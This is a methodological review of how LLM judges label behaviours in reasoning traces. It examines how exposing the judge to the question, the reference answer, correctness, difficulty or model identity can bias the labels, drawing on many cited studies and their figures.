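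They then applied mediation analysis to the association between difficulty and corrected directness. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, strategy shifting statistically accounts for 82% of the association and uncertainty monitoring for 98%. They calculated each share separately, so the shares overlap and don't have to add up to 100%.

Difficulty is the starting point of path a, so it was the most important field to withhold. Suppose that path a is really 0.4 and that a behaviour accounts for 60% of the association. If seeing the difficulty changed the judge's labels enough to raise path a to 0.5, the share would rise to 75%, because it is proportional to path a. The trajectory metrics, such as directness, are the end point of path b. If the judge saw directness and let it affect the labels, the labelling itself would create part of path b. The judge could also infer something about length from directness.

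Correctness has no direct role in the calculation, but it hints at difficulty, so it can distort path a too.

Model identity is less simple. Each calculation uses one model's traces, so the name is constant, but it could still make the judge stricter or more lenient. If ambiguous sentences are more common on hard problems, a more lenient judge would produce a steeper trend as well as a higher rate. This matters because the paper compares the models' profiles. All four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 have large shares for strategy shifting and uncertainty monitoring, whereas Phi-4-Reasoning has 85% for verification and −6% for uncertainty monitoring. A judge given the names, or told which model was the reasoning half of a pair, could have produced some of that contrast.

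The judge receives no domain field, because each run covers one domain and a trace about a programming problem would reveal it anyway. The domain is also constant in this analysis, so knowing it can do little harm.

Because these fields were withheld, seeing them could not have influenced the judges' labels behind the 82% and 98% figures. The paper doesn't show how much difference this made, because it has no comparison arm in which the judges saw the metadata. The labels might have been almost identical if they had. Withholding the fields also leaves clues in the text. A judge can infer that a problem was hard from a trace full of abandoned approaches, which are also what the judge is counting.

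Another concern is that two of the three judges are also baselines in the study. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is the baseline for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model with the 82% and 98% shares. The paper reports behaviour labels for both baselines' own traces, so each of these two judges voted on text it had written. All three judges are among the 32 models whose successes and failures set the difficulty scale, although three of 32 can't have changed it much.

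The judges' weakness probably helped to keep them blind, because they could rarely work out for themselves whether a solution was right. The study's ability estimates imply that on a programming problem that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves half the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would succeed about 9% of the time, Gemma about 4% and Llama about 3%. But judges this weak may also fail to recognise a change of algorithm, and the agreement figures don't rule this out because they compare the judges with one another, not with people. Most of the disagreements are about whether a sentence is self-correction or strategy shifting, a distinction that matters because strategy shifting gets 82% and self-correction −1%.

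Appendix F describes the prompt but doesn't print it, which leaves open some questions that a saved prompt would answer. The judges read the "full reasoning trace" according to one paragraph and the solution segment according to another. Every sentence must get a label, but none of the six definitions covers a sentence that just carries on with the work. Gemma 2 has a context window of 8,192 tokens, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged about 40,000 tokens of reasoning per programming problem in one of the paper's experiments, so someone presumably divided or shortened the traces for that judge.

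Gjølbye and colleagues call the behavioural results descriptive because the labels and the path measurements come from the same text. That reading would be right even if the judges had been perfectly blind.

### Extracting a conclusion and quoting the trace

Other researchers have limited what the judge does as well as what it sees. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then pushed back up to eight times with remarks such as "Are you sure?". They looked for cases where the trace still reached the right answer but the model gave a wrong one. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, this happened in about half the cases where Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, first abandoned a correct answer.

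The study's judge reads the trace, cut to 6,000 characters, and the list of valid answer letters. It replies with the letter of the trace's conclusion, or N if there is no clear conclusion. It never sees the question or the reference answer, and a later step compares its letter with the correct one. If a capable judge saw the question, it might solve the problem and report its own answer, which would usually be correct and so would inflate the category the study is about.

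Qwen3-32B was both the judge and the main model under study, so the researchers had GPT-4o repeat the task on a sample that included 100 traces from this category. GPT-4o gave the same letter for 86 of them, answered N for 13 and gave a different letter for one. It never answered N in the control cases where trace and answer were both right. So some traces in the key category are less clear than the label suggests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may be slightly overcounting. The length limit may be another weakness, because if the software keeps the beginning of a long trace, the judge may miss a conclusion at the end.

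*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* gives its judge the problem, the final answer and the trace. As a safeguard, the judge must answer most questions, such as how the model broke ties or whether it checked its result, by quoting the trace word for word, or return null if there is nothing to quote. A text search can then confirm that each quotation is real, but it can't reveal passages the judge overlooked. A judge that knows the final answer might also search harder for a verification step when the answer looks right.

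Quotation also helps less when the judge must evaluate the trace. The same judge must decide whether the trace follows a reference strategy, answering yes, partly or no. When two more judges labeled a subset, agreement among the three on the model's strategy was 0.64 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. All three agreed on about 95% of traces for two of the solution types, but on only 43% for the third, where models sometimes gave a valid argument that wasn't the textbook one.

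This protocol may also accidentally reveal correctness to the judge. The questions and the reference strategy vary with the type of solution and with whether the problem has a solution at all. A judge could perhaps infer from the wording that no solution exists, and so whether the model's answer was right.

A third option is to tell the judge what to ignore. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* uses a prompt that asks the judge whether a model treated a problem as solvable, and tells it not to decide whether the problem is solvable or the answer is correct. The true status comes from the dataset afterwards. Such an instruction is easy to add and makes the task clearer, but it only works if the judge follows it, so it should be used in addition to withholding information, not instead of it.

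Li and colleagues' protocol is the safer of the first two when the researcher needs a single fact from each trace. Quotation suits a study that needs to describe how the model worked, as long as someone checks what the judge left out.

### What a judge loses without the question

The question is the hardest field to decide on, because withholding it makes problem restatement harder to label. Problem restatement is one of Gjølbye and colleagues' six behaviours, yet their judges don't receive the question. If a trace contains "so each value must be at most 100", the judge can't check whether the model is repeating a condition or has worked one out. Strategy shifting and uncertainty monitoring depend much more on wording, so the main results are probably less affected.

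A judge can't apply Amonkar and colleagues' definition without the question. In one of their examples, three people need a half-hour meeting, and one of them doesn't want to meet after 9:30. Concluding that the meeting must end by 9:30 counts as interpreting the problem, while checking the other two calendars and settling on 9:00 counts as solving it. A judge that hasn't seen the problem would have trouble telling these apart. Li and colleagues' judge has a milder version of this difficulty, because it may have to choose N when a trace ends with the text of an option instead of its letter.

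If the judge sees the question, it can estimate the difficulty and, if it is capable enough, work out the answer. Like telling the judge the difficulty, this should have little effect on a comparison between models that answered the same problems, but it can affect how the labels appear to vary with difficulty and how they relate to accuracy.

A reasonable rule is to show the judge the question only for behaviours whose definitions refer to it. If all behaviours must share one prompt, a judge that can't solve the problems is safer, as long as it can follow the traces well enough to label them. Labelling a sample with and without the question would show how much it affects the labels.

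| Field | Reasons to show it | Reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The judge can tell a repeated condition from a deduced one | The judge can estimate the difficulty and may work out the answer |
| Model's final answer | Some labels concern whether the answer follows from the trace | A capable judge can check whether it is right |
| Reference answer or correctness flag | A few definitions refer to real errors | It can create a false link between behaviour and accuracy, and a program can usually add correctness later |
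| Model identity, type or pair | Almost none; a neutral note can explain an unusual format | It can distort comparisons between models |
| Difficulty | A definition may concern effort out of proportion to the problem | It can distort trends over difficulty, and it hints at correctness |
| Trace length, segment count, hidden-state measurements | The judge should know when it is reading an excerpt | They hint at difficulty, and an analysis may use them as outcomes |
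| Experimental condition | The definition may need adapting to altered text | It can distort the comparison between conditions |
| Domain | Definitions can use suitable examples, and the text usually reveals it anyway | It can distort comparisons between domains |
| Cue words or labels from an earlier step | They direct the judge to the relevant passage in a long trace | The judge may copy them, so agreement with them means less |

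## Showing or hiding correctness and the reference answer

A judge that has the reference answer can find mistakes it would otherwise miss, but it can also let whether the final answer is right affect labels that are supposed to depend only on the trace. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, by Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, shows how hard it is to separate these two effects once the labels are made. The study examines whether the behaviours that reasoning training makes more common are also the ones associated with correct answers. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 models, and for each trace it received the question, the reference answer and the model's full output.

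The reply form also makes the judge consider correctness, because the judge has to state whether the reasoning leads to the correct answer before labelling any of the nine behaviours. Every behaviour label may therefore depend partly on that statement. The prompt tells the judge to evaluate each metric independently, but nothing in the procedure enforces this.

### Confidence calibration in right and wrong traces

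For the 8,282 traces from text-only models, about 62% of which reached the right answer, the labels came out as follows.

| Behaviour | Share of right traces | Share of wrong traces | Behavioral Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | 93.9% | 15.4% | +80.3 |
| Confidence calibration | 84.7% | 0.6% | +79.6 |
| Self-awareness | 56.7% | 4.6% | +52.7 |
| Goal tracking | 88.9% | 43.7% | +52.5 |
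| Evidence citation | 93.5% | 62.3% | +49.1 |
| Planning | 86.9% | 69.1% | +26.3 |
| Self-correction | 27.9% | 18.2% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22.2% | 21.4% | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 20.1% | 30.8% | −13.9 |

The confidence calibration row is the most striking. GPT-4o gave this label to only about 18 of some 3,150 wrong traces, although the label's definition doesn't mention the answer. The label applies when the model's confidence matches the strength of its reasoning, so a model that gets lost, admits it and gives a hesitant wrong answer should qualify. GPT-4o found expressions of doubt in about 970 of the wrong traces, but at most about 2% of those can also have the calibration label.

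This could be a real association. Benchmarks require an answer, so a model that has voiced doubt usually still commits to one, and a firm wrong answer is overconfident. Almost any wrong answer also involves a weak step, so part of the link is true by definition. And a model on the right track has good reason to become more confident. In one of the paper's examples, a model solves 2⁸ = 4ˣ, substitutes the result back, solves the equation again with logarithms, and sounds more confident each time.

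Alternatively, GPT-4o may have used the reference answer to decide how strong the reasoning was. Two more of the paper's examples show how this could happen. In one, a model converting a point to polar coordinates writes that it is confused, works out the angle again and gets it right. The paper lists this trace under both uncertainty and calibration. In the other, a model can't decide whether a spinning skater ends up facing east or west, writes that it is confused, and gets the answer wrong. The paper lists this trace under uncertainty alone, although the model's confidence arguably matched its weak reasoning quite well.

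Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, strongly suggest that the reference answer influenced the judge's labels. The judge, GPT-4o, marked 794 of 1,386 responses from seven frontier models as calibrated. Only about one of those 794 was wrong, compared with about 460 of all 1,386. GPT-4o answers only about half of these questions correctly, so it could hardly have recognised nearly every confident mistake without the reference answer.

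*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an idea of how GPT-4o would have judged answers without the reference. It asked judges whether answers by Qwen3-8B were right, without giving them a reference answer. When shown the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 29% of the wrong answers to short factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, and 20 of the 30 wrong answers to school mathematics problems. These are verdicts on correctness, not calibration labels, but a judge that accepts a wrong answer is unlikely to label the confidence behind it excessive.

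Both explanations can be true. GPT-4o may have used the reference answer to find real flaws, which would make its labels more accurate but also make the Lift depend on GPT-4o having seen that answer. This dependence matters for training, which Nyandwi and colleagues suggest should reward calibrated confidence. If the reward comes from a judge without a reference answer, it will apply a different label from the one behind the 79.6 points.

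### Which of the study's findings are exposed

The labels in the table are roughly in order of how much evaluation they need. Those that depend on wording, such as self-correction and uncertainty acknowledgment, have small or negative Lifts, while those that require assessing the reasoning have large ones. Self-awareness looks like an exception, because it is defined by wording in which the model notes that the available information doesn't settle some conclusion. But GPT-4o found this in 53% of reasoning-model traces on MATH-500, whose problems are supposed to contain everything needed to solve them. It seems to have used the label partly to express general approval. The authors also report that judges agreed less on this behaviour than on most.

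This affects the paper's main conclusion, that training amplifies behaviours that don't predict success. The three amplified behaviours (self-correction, hypothesis testing and uncertainty acknowledgment) have recognisable wording, so a correctness flag has less influence on how the judge labels them. Their small Lifts are probably close to the true values, but the contrast with the large Lifts at the top of the table may be partly due to the flag.

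The finding that reasoning training amplifies these behaviours is much less likely to result from a judge favouring right answers. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, reasoning models were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones (54.1% against 58.4%) but corrected themselves in 21.5% of traces, compared with 3.3% for ordinary models. A judge that favoured right answers would have narrowed this gap in self-correction.

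The paper's Recovery Rate, the accuracy among traces in which the judge found at least one failure, such as a logical error or a skipped step, is also vulnerable. Traces without a detected failure were right 96% to 99% of the time, so the judge found a failure in nearly every trace that reached a wrong answer. If it searched less carefully in traces that reached a right answer, it missed failures the model recovered from, and the true Recovery Rates are higher than reported.

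For models that handle images, the protocol lists the judge's inputs as the question, the reference answer and the output, and doesn't mention the image. If the judge never saw the image, its label for accurate visual claims, which has a Lift of 60.9 points, must have depended heavily on whether the model's answer was right.

### What the study's checks can exclude

Nyandwi and colleagues checked their labels in more ways than most. In one check, three other judges, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini models, labeled 600 of the MATH-500 traces. Agreement on the calibration label (κ) was between 0.56 and 0.81, so the label isn't specific to GPT-4o. But the paper doesn't describe a different prompt for these judges, and if they also saw the reference answer, that could explain their agreement.

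Judges could reach such agreement while reading little of the trace. A rule that ignores the trace and marks confidence as calibrated whenever the answer is right would agree with GPT-4o on 90% of all the text-only traces (κ = 0.80). On MATH-500 alone, κ would be roughly 0.7, well within the range of the three real judges.

People also checked 120 traces for six behaviours and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of the 720 decisions. GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to have badly misread the traces. The paper doesn't state whether the checkers could see the reference answer or GPT-4o's labels, and seeing either could have made them more likely to agree. It also gives only one agreement figure for all six behaviours, so readers can't tell whether the roughly 35 disagreements were spread evenly or whether many were calibration labels on wrong traces, where they would matter most.

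The paper tested whether labelling errors could have produced the ranking by randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels, repeating this 1,000 times. At 20%, the Lift for calibration fell from 79.6 to 47.7 points, but the order of the behaviours hardly changed. Random flips are non-differential error, meaning they don't depend on whether the answer was correct, so they can't reproduce the bias of a judge influenced by correctness.

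Flips that depend on the outcome behave very differently. For example, hypothesis testing has a Lift of only 1 point. Removing the label from a fifth of the wrong traces that have it, and adding it to a twentieth of the right traces that lack it, changes 4% of the labels and raises the Lift to 12 points, about the same as for self-correction.

The same-question comparison controls for difficulty, since easy questions might produce both confident traces and right answers. It used eight traces from Qwen3-4B on each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared traces of the same problem with and without each label. Calibrated traces were still more accurate, by 31 points for the reasoning model and 52 for the ordinary one, so difficulty can't explain the whole association. But the judge still knew which of the eight traces had succeeded, and that knowledge could explain all of it.

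These figures show that the judge wasn't labeling traces on correctness alone. If nearly all the calibrated traces from the reasoning model were right, then the uncalibrated traces of the same problems were right about 69% of the time. GPT-4o often withheld the calibration label from traces with right answers, though it seems to have rarely given the label to traces with wrong ones.

The comparison with lucky guesses gives only weak support for the same conclusion. The judge rarely labeled confidence as calibrated when it labeled a right answer lucky, but it assigned both labels in the same reply. A judge that has labeled reasoning invalid would naturally label confidence in that reasoning misplaced, so the comparison mostly tests whether the judge was consistent. It also covers only right answers, while the suspicious figure is the 0.6% among wrong ones.

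The most independent check uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's hidden states. Here the hidden states came from the Qwen3-4B models that wrote the traces, which were not given the reference answer. Among correct traces, the probe predicted the calibration label with an AUC of 0.77 for the reasoning model and 0.89 for the ordinary one. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random labelled trace above a random unlabelled one, so guessing would give 0.5. Since every trace in this comparison was correct, knowledge of the outcome can't have produced the result. The label must track some other property of successful traces, which might be calibration or something simpler, such as how easily the model solved the problem.

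The same test couldn't be run on wrong traces, where a leak would have had most of its effect, because the judge had marked too few of them as calibrated (about 4 of 238 for the reasoning model and 2 of 305 for the ordinary one).

The paper's final experiment tried to use the ranking. One prompt told Qwen3-4B to let its confidence track its reasoning, to identify the right domain framework and to notice missing information. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. Another prompt told it to express doubt at every step, and accuracy fell to 80.2%. These scores don't depend on the judge's labels, so leakage can't have affected them. But each prompt changes several things at once, and the paper calls the experiment preliminary.

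The prompts may also have worked without changing calibration. On MATH-500, the first prompt raised the share of traces labeled calibrated from 58.6% to 62.0%. If nearly all the traces with that label were right, the judge gave it to 69% of right traces without the prompt and 68% with it, so the extra right answers could account for the whole increase. On GPQA, the prompt for constant doubt lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 45.6% but raised the share labeled calibrated from 15.6% to 23.3%, which is further evidence that the judge wasn't simply copying correctness into its calibration labels.

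The paper reports no labelling without the reference answer, so none of these checks measures the effect of showing it to the judge. The published counts allow a rough bound. If a blind judge had marked all of the roughly 970 doubting wrong traces as calibrated and changed nothing else, the Lift would have been 55 points instead of 79.6. If it had also marked only half of the right traces as calibrated, the Lift would have been about 18. The association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Relabelling a few hundred traces without the reference answer would narrow this range far more than adding another judge with the same prompt.

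### Experiments on models that know the outcome

Direct evidence on how language models react to a known outcome comes mostly from tasks other than behaviour labelling. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) adapted hindsight experiments done with humans. The models read 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, they learned that one of the outcomes had happened and estimated how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone. Some of these prompts included an instruction to set the outcome aside.

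Fischhoff's participants raised their estimates of an outcome's probability when they knew it had happened. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort for this effect. When told to set the known outcome aside, they all gave it a lower probability than they had beforehand. The shifts were small but statistically reliable, averaging about 4 points for Gemini at high effort. Without the instruction, estimates were higher by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for Gemini at high effort, both below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

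Jhang doesn't identify the cause. The models may have overcorrected, or they may have seen the situations in training, since these come from a public dataset. Judging whether reasoning is sound is also a different task from estimating a probability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge told to ignore a correctness flag will be neutral, or that any remaining bias will favour right answers. Jhang also cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models showed the expected bias, shifting their judgments of clinical timelines towards the known outcome.

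*GPT as a measurement tool*, by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, evaluated GPT models on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already annotated, such as rating how favourable a speech is to innovation. It concludes that the models don't infer one attribute of a text from its other attributes. If that holds for reasoning traces, a judge could see that an answer is wrong and still label the rest fairly. But when the answer is wrong, a reference answer shows the judge that there is an error to find, whereas an attribute of a speech is only one more thing to notice in the text.

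Research on failure attribution is closer to trace labelling. When several language-model agents fail at a shared task, a judge has to find the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They tested judges with and without the correct answer to the task. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

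Every log in Who&When is of a failed run, and the judge has this information in both settings. The settings differ in whether it also has the correct answer. The comparison can therefore show whether the content of a reference answer helps a judge find an error. It can't show whether a judge finds more errors when it has been told that the run failed, which is the question that matters for behaviour labelling. Testing that would require successful runs as well. The headline figures also average the two settings.

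More recent benchmarks have the same limit. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also calculates its scores only from failed runs. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5.1 grades explanations of failures against explanations written by people, and two other judges rank the models in nearly the same order. The judge has to see the human reference there because its task is to compare explanations with it. The agreement between judges suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but it doesn't show that the reference has no influence.

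### When the judge needs the reference answer

The case for showing the reference answer is strongest when the judge has to find errors in work it couldn't do itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that judges grade answers more reliably when they have a correct reference written by a person, especially on questions they can't answer.

Judges without a reference also report errors in correct solutions. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started from 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had approved every step. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini read each solution and named the first inconsistent step, if they found one. They reported an error in 55%, 49% and 40% of the solutions, respectively. When Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a plausible but illogical one, the judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of solutions but identified the replaced step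 in only 56% to 68%.

False alarms at this rate matter for labels such as "lucky guess", which a judge can't apply without knowing whether the answer is right. A researcher could split the definition, as described earlier, by having a blind judge label the logic and a program add correctness. But with judges like these, that method would mislabel 40 to 55 of every 100 sound solutions with right answers as lucky guesses. A judge that knew the answers were right would probably raise fewer false alarms.

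A judge told that the final answer is right would probably also miss more real errors. Mittal and Arike changed only one step in the middle of each solution and left the others as they were, so the altered solutions presumably still ended in the right answer. Knowing this would have given a judge a reason to overlook the broken step. A full reference solution is more useful than an answer for finding errors, because the judge can compare the steps instead of reasoning backwards from the result.

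In the same study, Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even at 70%, the average rating stayed around 3. The reference ratings were lower, and came from GPT-4.1, which saw the complete solution and a list of the deleted steps. Some of the difference surely comes from the judges missing real gaps, since a judge can't easily notice the absence of steps it has never seen. But knowing exactly what was missing may also have made GPT-4.1 too strict.

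If a definition requires the outcome, the prompt can limit how the judge uses it. The failure-attribution prompt in *AECG* (2026) is a good example. It shows the judge the outcome and asks whether a stored skill, a set of instructions that an agent had applied, contributed to the failure. The judge must find the earliest step that went wrong, link a specific clause of the skill to an observed action, and consider other explanations, including failures that began before the agent applied the skill. It may also abstain. A judge labeling traces could similarly have to quote the flawed step and explain why it would be flawed even if the answer had been right. This makes unsupported labels easier to spot, but it doesn't ensure that the judge searches right and wrong traces equally hard.

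### Wrong reference answers

Some benchmark reference answers are wrong, and a judge that sees one may follow it. The judge then looks for a flaw in a sound trace and often reports one. The program that scores the answers uses the same reference, so the label and the score are both wrong.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 traces reach the true answer, and a blind judge labels the reasoning as sound in 90% of those and 10% of the others. With perfect references, the Lift is 79 points. Now suppose 5% of the references are wrong, so the program scores 30 of the 600 correct traces as failures. The blind judge still labels 27 of those 30 as sound, and its Lift falls to 75. An exposed judge that relies on the references labels only 3 of them as sound, and its Lift is 79. The exposed judge therefore appears to predict accuracy better, even though its labels are worse.

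Blind labels can also help find faulty reference answers. When a blind judge labels the reasoning sound and several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, a person should check the item. A judge that has seen the reference is less likely to flag such an item.

### How a trace reveals its own outcome

A judge can still infer whether the model's answer is correct when it isn't shown the reference answer. It may solve the problem itself, or it may find signs of failure in the trace, such as a sentence cut off at the model's length limit or a contradiction the model never resolved.

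Tu and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much a blind judge knows. On the factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 83% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones when it could read the reasoning. On the mathematics problems, it accepted 96% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. The differences, 0.54 and 0.29, measure how well its beliefs separated right from wrong answers. If a judge reacts to its own belief as strongly as it would to a correctness flag, the false gap is multiplied by these differences. The 17-point false gap between right and wrong traces in the earlier self-correction example would then shrink to about 9 points on the factual questions and 5 on the mathematics problems.

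A blind judge's beliefs about correctness also depend on how well the trace reads. Smaller judges were easily persuaded by the reasoning. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted half of the wrong answers to the factual questions when it saw only the answer, and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Hiding the reference answer therefore makes the judge guess whether the answer is correct, and that guess depends partly on how fluent the reasoning is. Fluency may also be related to the behaviours under study.

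Traces can even contain false information about the outcome. In one of Nyandwi and colleagues' examples, a model correctly works out that the smallest possible value of x is 1. It then writes that the correct answer is 3, although the question doesn't mention 3. After considering why 1 isn't acceptable, it answers 3. A judge without the reference answer could accept this claim and treat the correct derivation as the mistake.

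### Masking the final answer

A researcher can also hide the answer that the trace gives. The simplest way is to delete the last sentence, but the answer often appears earlier too. In the train example, deleting sentence 6 leaves the arrival time in sentence 4. Cutting the trace from the point where the answer first appears is more thorough, but it would also remove sentence 5, the only verification in the trace.

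The number of behaviours lost by cutting a trace depends on where they occur. Nyandwi and colleagues located four behaviours in samples of 253 to 300 reasoning-model traces. On average, each behaviour first appeared about a third of the way through or a little earlier, while the model committed to its answer 79% to 94% of the way through. The behaviour came before the answer in 99% of cases for self-correction, 97% for hypothesis testing, 95% for uncertainty acknowledgment and 91% for calibration. So for whole-trace labels, cutting where the model commits to its answer would lose 1% to 9% of the positive cases.

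The loss would be larger for counts, because these figures cover only the first occurrence in each trace. It would probably be largest for verification, which wasn't one of the four behaviours and often follows the answer it checks. Cutting could also introduce differential error. For instance, if models check right answers more briefly than wrong ones, the cut removes more text from the wrong traces.

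Replacing the answer with a neutral placeholder keeps the rest of the text, but a program can't safely replace every match. In the trace about 2⁸ = 4ˣ, 4 is both the answer and the base of the power. Replacing every 4 would make the trace unreadable, and replacing only the statement "x = 4" would leave the check that 4⁴ = 256, which reveals the answer. A person or another language model would have to choose which passages to replace, and the judge could often still reconstruct the answer from the remaining steps.

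One method that Zhang and colleagues tested doesn't require editing the text. The judge reads a log one step at a time, decides after each step whether a mistake has occurred, and stops at the first one, so it never sees how the run continues. This method would also suit sentence-level behaviour labels, since most self-corrections and expressions of doubt can be recognised without the text that follows. However, it takes many more calls to the judge and doesn't work for labels that concern the whole trace.

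For labels that rest on wording, withholding the reference answer and masking the final statement is usually worth the small loss. Masking needs more care for calibration labels, because the judge has to compare the confidence of the conclusion with the reasoning before it. The placeholder should therefore replace only the value, so that "I'm fairly sure it's 16:15" becomes "I'm fairly sure it's [answer]".

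## Showing or hiding which model wrote the trace

Authorship can affect a judge's labels even when the prompt doesn't name the model that wrote the trace. The judge may infer the author from the style of the text. It may also favour the trace without recognising it if the two models are related, for instance because a developer trained one on the other's output. These effects are harder to deal with than the name, which a prompt can simply leave out.

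### Labels for human and machine authors

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two texts. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt named a supposed source for each text, such as "a human author" or "a large language model (LLM)". They then swapped the labels and asked again. They measured the change in how often a judge picked the first text, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

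On the stories, all six judges favoured the text with the human label. The shift was 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o, 25 for both Qwen3-235B and Claude 3 Haiku, and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. On the factual answers, the shift was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama.

The judges also had to give a reason for each choice. They mentioned the authorship label in at most 2% of cases, and most never mentioned it, so reading a judge's explanations will reveal almost no sign of this bias. A mention also doesn't prove that a label influenced the choice. Qwen3-235B referred to labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of the factual answers, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

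*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study with two judges, found that they never mentioned the labels. It ranks the labels, from most to least preferred, as expert, human, language model and unknown source. Parts of that ranking rest on little evidence. Only GPT-4o saw the expert label, and only on ELI5 against "unknown". It picked the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and 44% when the labels were reversed, a shift of 18 points, compared with 7 for human against unknown. On the same questions, GPT-4o preferred human to machine by 4 points and machine to unknown by 4 points, each a net change of four verdicts in 100. Even if only four verdicts changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The preference for human authors on the stories is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose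 the first story 83% of the time when it had the human label and 61% when it had the machine label.

For trace labelling, this matters most in studies that include solutions written by people for comparison.

### Real model names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) attached true and false model names to the same texts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts without names, with the right names, and with the names swapped in two different ways. Claude voted for its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% with the right names, and 18% when its posts had Gemini's name on them. Gemini's votes for its own posts fell from 45% without names to 11% with the right names. The exact figures are uncertain because there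 were only ten titles, but changing the names shifted votes by up to 50 points and ratings of single qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12. A behaviour label is more like a rating than a vote, since the judge assesses one text instead of choosing between several.

Researchers use "compassion fade", a term borrowed loosely from psychology, for the effect of a well-known model's name on a judge's verdict. It was one of twelve biases in CALM, a set of tests that Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of these tests on newer judges. For compassion fade, they took 439 pairs of answers and put the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, on the worse answer and the name of an old one, such as Llama-2-7B, on the better answer. They counted the verdicts that changed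 and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the original prompt twice.

By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 10 verdicts in 100 and GPT-4o changed 6. Of the five language models from 2026, four changed 1 or 2, and the fifth, Claude Haiku 5.5, changed 6 (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). All the judges had an instruction not to favour certain names, so they might do worse without it.

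The study's main subject is typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as the 2026 language models, a useful saving for anyone with hundreds of thousands of traces to label. But names affect them more than they affect those newer judges. Names changed between 2% and 21% of the decision models' verdicts, and three of the eight models exceeded the study's threshold for bias.

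The effect of letting a judge reason before it decides is less certain. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) told the small model Qwen3 4B that one of two answers came from Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. On average, its verdicts were consistent in 91.2% of cases without reasoning and 93.2% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning problems, where consistency rose from 86.5% to 96.6%. It fell slightly on both sets of chat questions. An irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter disturbed the verdicts about as much, with consistency of 89.2% without reasoning and 93.8% with it. The judge may therefore have been reacting to any added sentence, not to the names.

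Small average effects can also hide large effects on single texts. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used four texts that Popov had written and never put online, so no model could have seen them before. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each text from 0 to 10 for writing quality, 152 times under each of six file names, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Most of the average differences between kinds of file name were 0.2 points or less. Yet for Sonnet, a file name that credited Claude instead of a rival model lowered one text's score by 0.56 and raised another's by 0.75. These shifts are large given that Sonnet's average scores for the four texts differed by at most 1.9 points.

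In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by models from the three judges' families. This time all three judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the file name credited a language model than when it credited a person. So current models still prefer human authors, but only slightly. Accidentally pasting a file name into a prompt probably won't ruin a study, though it could change the labels of individual traces.

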